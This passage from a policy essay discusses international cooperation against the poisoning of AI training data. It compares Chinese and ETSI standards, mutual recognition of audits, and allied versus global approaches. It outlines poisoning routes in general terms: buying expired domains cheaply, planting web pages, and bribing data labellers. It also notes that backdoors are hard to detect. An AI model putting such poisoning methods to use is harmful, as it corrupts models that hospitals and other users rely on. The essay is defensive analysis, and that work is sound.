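| How would it treat correct-looking answers from a manipulated teacher model? | As poisoning, though filters rarely find it | As acceptable, unless something else reveals the manipulation |

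China's approach has some advantages. The 31 risks include inaccurate content in sensitive services such as medical information, so a false page about chest pain would count as a risk if a reviewer recognised it as false. The technical document also barred one person from both labelling data and reviewing the labels in the same task, which would make it harder for a bribed clinician to corrupt the labels. ETSI's provisions on training data contain nothing so specific.

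A single standard would still have to define harmful data. European and American members could hardly approve a definition that included political content, but one without it would omit what China's own rules are largely for. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET's translation of a 2024 Chinese draft, defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China finalised that standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation. This makes the standard difficult for foreign suppliers to follow or foreign committees to borrow from.

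Companies can comply with both approaches, since nothing in the ETSI text forbids the extra screening. A Chinese developer could keep the hashes and source records that ETSI asks for and also apply the 5% limit. The parts on records and labellers could become common rules if the drafters did not try to set common rules on content. It is less clear how well they would work in China. CSET notes that the final Chinese text added detail on personal information and copyright, but questions how enforceable the text's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

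### Accepting another country's assessment

If a British laboratory examined the triage assistant and found its records in order, a hospital in Toronto or Munich could save time and money by relying on that result. British and Canadian ministers have not gone as far as promising that hospitals will be able to do this. The EU's AI Act does allow a testing body outside the EU to act as a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with that body's country.

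Older technology offers some precedents. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, but only for less demanding evaluations. In 2021, Singapore and Finland agreed to accept each other's security labels for smart devices, which both drew on an ETSI standard published the year before. Singapore soon reached a similar agreement with Germany.

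A laboratory can quickly check whether a smart lock still has a factory password, but it can't quickly check whether a large model has a backdoor. The AI institutes' joint exercises suggest that two honest laboratories might disagree about the same model. Governments would be rash to accept each other's findings on poisoning before they agree on a test that works.

They could accept each other's checks of paperwork much sooner. An auditor in Leeds can draw 100 entries from a supplier's source records, confirm that the addresses and dates are there, and recompute the hashes. A colleague in Toronto repeating these steps should get the same result. Under an agreement limited to such checks, the hospital would still not have known about the planted pages in advance, but hospitals in both countries would have had the same records to follow afterwards.

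### Whether practice has changed

National standards bodies have adopted the ETSI standard. Serbia, for example, published it unchanged, in English, on 31 March 2026. Serbia is outside the EU, so the standard has some reach beyond EU law. But adoption is weak evidence of use, because a standard can be listed in a national catalogue without any company having read it.

Certificates are weaker evidence than they could be because they don't all mean the same thing. One issued before ETSI published its specification for assessing conformity may reflect a careful audit or only a short conversation, so a buyer should ask which method the assessor used.

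Surveys need similar care. The SANS skills survey, run by a company that sells training, can't show whether anyone follows the guidance on data. A useful survey would ask about particular acts, such as whether the organisation checked the hash of the last dataset it downloaded. The published results would include how many people were asked, how many replied and who paid for the survey. Even then, organisations that check hashes would be more likely to answer.

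The best evidence of changed behaviour is still the count by Carlini and colleagues, who found that six of ten dataset maintainers had added integrity checks. Governments deserve little credit for this, because the researchers approached the maintainers directly and the detailed joint advice came two years later. People who don't read research papers may have learned about these checks from that advice, but nobody has measured this.

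Researchers could check whether poisoning has become harder by repeating Carlini and colleagues' domain pricing and download counts every year with current datasets. If $60 still bought control of 0.01% of a large collection, and most downloaders still ignored hashes, four years of guidance would have made little difference to that attack. A higher cost would be encouraging but not conclusive, because domain prices can rise for reasons unrelated to security.

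Attacks through ordinary web pages need a different measure. A team could place harmless marked documents on its own sites and ask developers how many reached the final training data. Governments could request the developers' cooperation when they negotiate access to test new models.

### What holds cooperation back

Some governments may want to poison other countries' AI, and Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. A government that plants material for rival models to learn from has no reason to help anyone find it. It may still attend the meetings, where it could learn what the others can detect. After Shenzhen, Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead.

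Agencies also protect what they know and how they learned it. If the NSA warned that a particular website was planting pages for a foreign service, that service would learn that the NSA had noticed and might work out how. Leaving out the evidence is safer for the agency, but a curator then has to delete material on trust. Sharing warnings is easier among the Five Eyes because they have long habits of secrecy. Triolo told VOA that whether the American-Chinese channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

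American policy has changed direction too. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That June the American AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and in 2026 it became CAISSI. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, and the international network dropped "safety institutes" from its title. After each renaming, foreign partners have to find out whether the people and duties have also changed. Much of the American technical work has continued. The NSA led the advice on AI data after the change of president, and American agencies still publish guidance with other countries.

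The larger disagreement is about regulation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the Shenzhen meeting the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination on security risks. Voluntary standards and warnings could continue under the US position, but a treaty with inspections probably could not be agreed. Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely, according to The Straits Times. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

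A shortage of staff makes it harder for poorer countries to take part. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, so an expert who gave it half of her working time would have spent two full years on one of many such documents. A ministry with three cybersecurity specialists can't spare one. The shortage may partly explain why the British consultation recorded no response from Africa or Latin America. Wealthier members could pay for experts from those regions to join committees, or circulate short drafts for comment by email, which would cost far less than another summit.

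### Are allies enough?

One argument for working mainly with allies is that a developer doesn't need an attacker's consent to check a hash or drop a suspect website. Organisations based in the United States run Wikipedia and Hugging Face, and many large developers and dataset curators work there or in allied countries. If they secure their sources, users elsewhere, including in China, also benefit. Allies can exchange intelligence they wouldn't share with a rival. A small group can also agree quickly because, like Britain and Canada, it doesn't need anyone else's vote.

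Wider cooperation also has drawbacks. An international text that every government can sign may contain little of substance, and detailed talks with a rival could reveal which attacks the defenders miss. On this view, officials would help hospitals more by persuading the remaining dataset maintainers to publish hashes than by spending that time in Shenzhen.

The opposing case is that AI products now depend on countries outside the alliance. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies give away capable models, and a small British supplier may well build on one. Allied agencies can scan the downloaded files, but they can't expect the developer to tell them which pages it trained on. Companies also hire people in poorer countries to label data, and if wages are low, a small bribe may be enough. Attackers can write in languages that few reviewers at the big developers read. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent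 Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point called for a global coalition when the Five Eyes issued their statement in June. His company sells security products, but that doesn't undermine his point that the threat is more than one country can handle.

Allies also sometimes differ in their approach, as the EU has made binding rules while the United States has relied mostly on voluntary ones. The American office responsible for testing changed its name twice in about a year.

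Cooperation among allies is probably enough for research on detection, screening the sources they control, and sharing intelligence about attackers. It isn't enough for tracing a fault through a base model trained outside the alliance, or for warning every developer who has copied a poisoned file. Warning developers doesn't require a treaty, though. An organization could publish a signed list of compromised domains and file hashes that developers in any country could download for free. It would need to let falsely accused sites appeal, and attackers would be able to read the list too.
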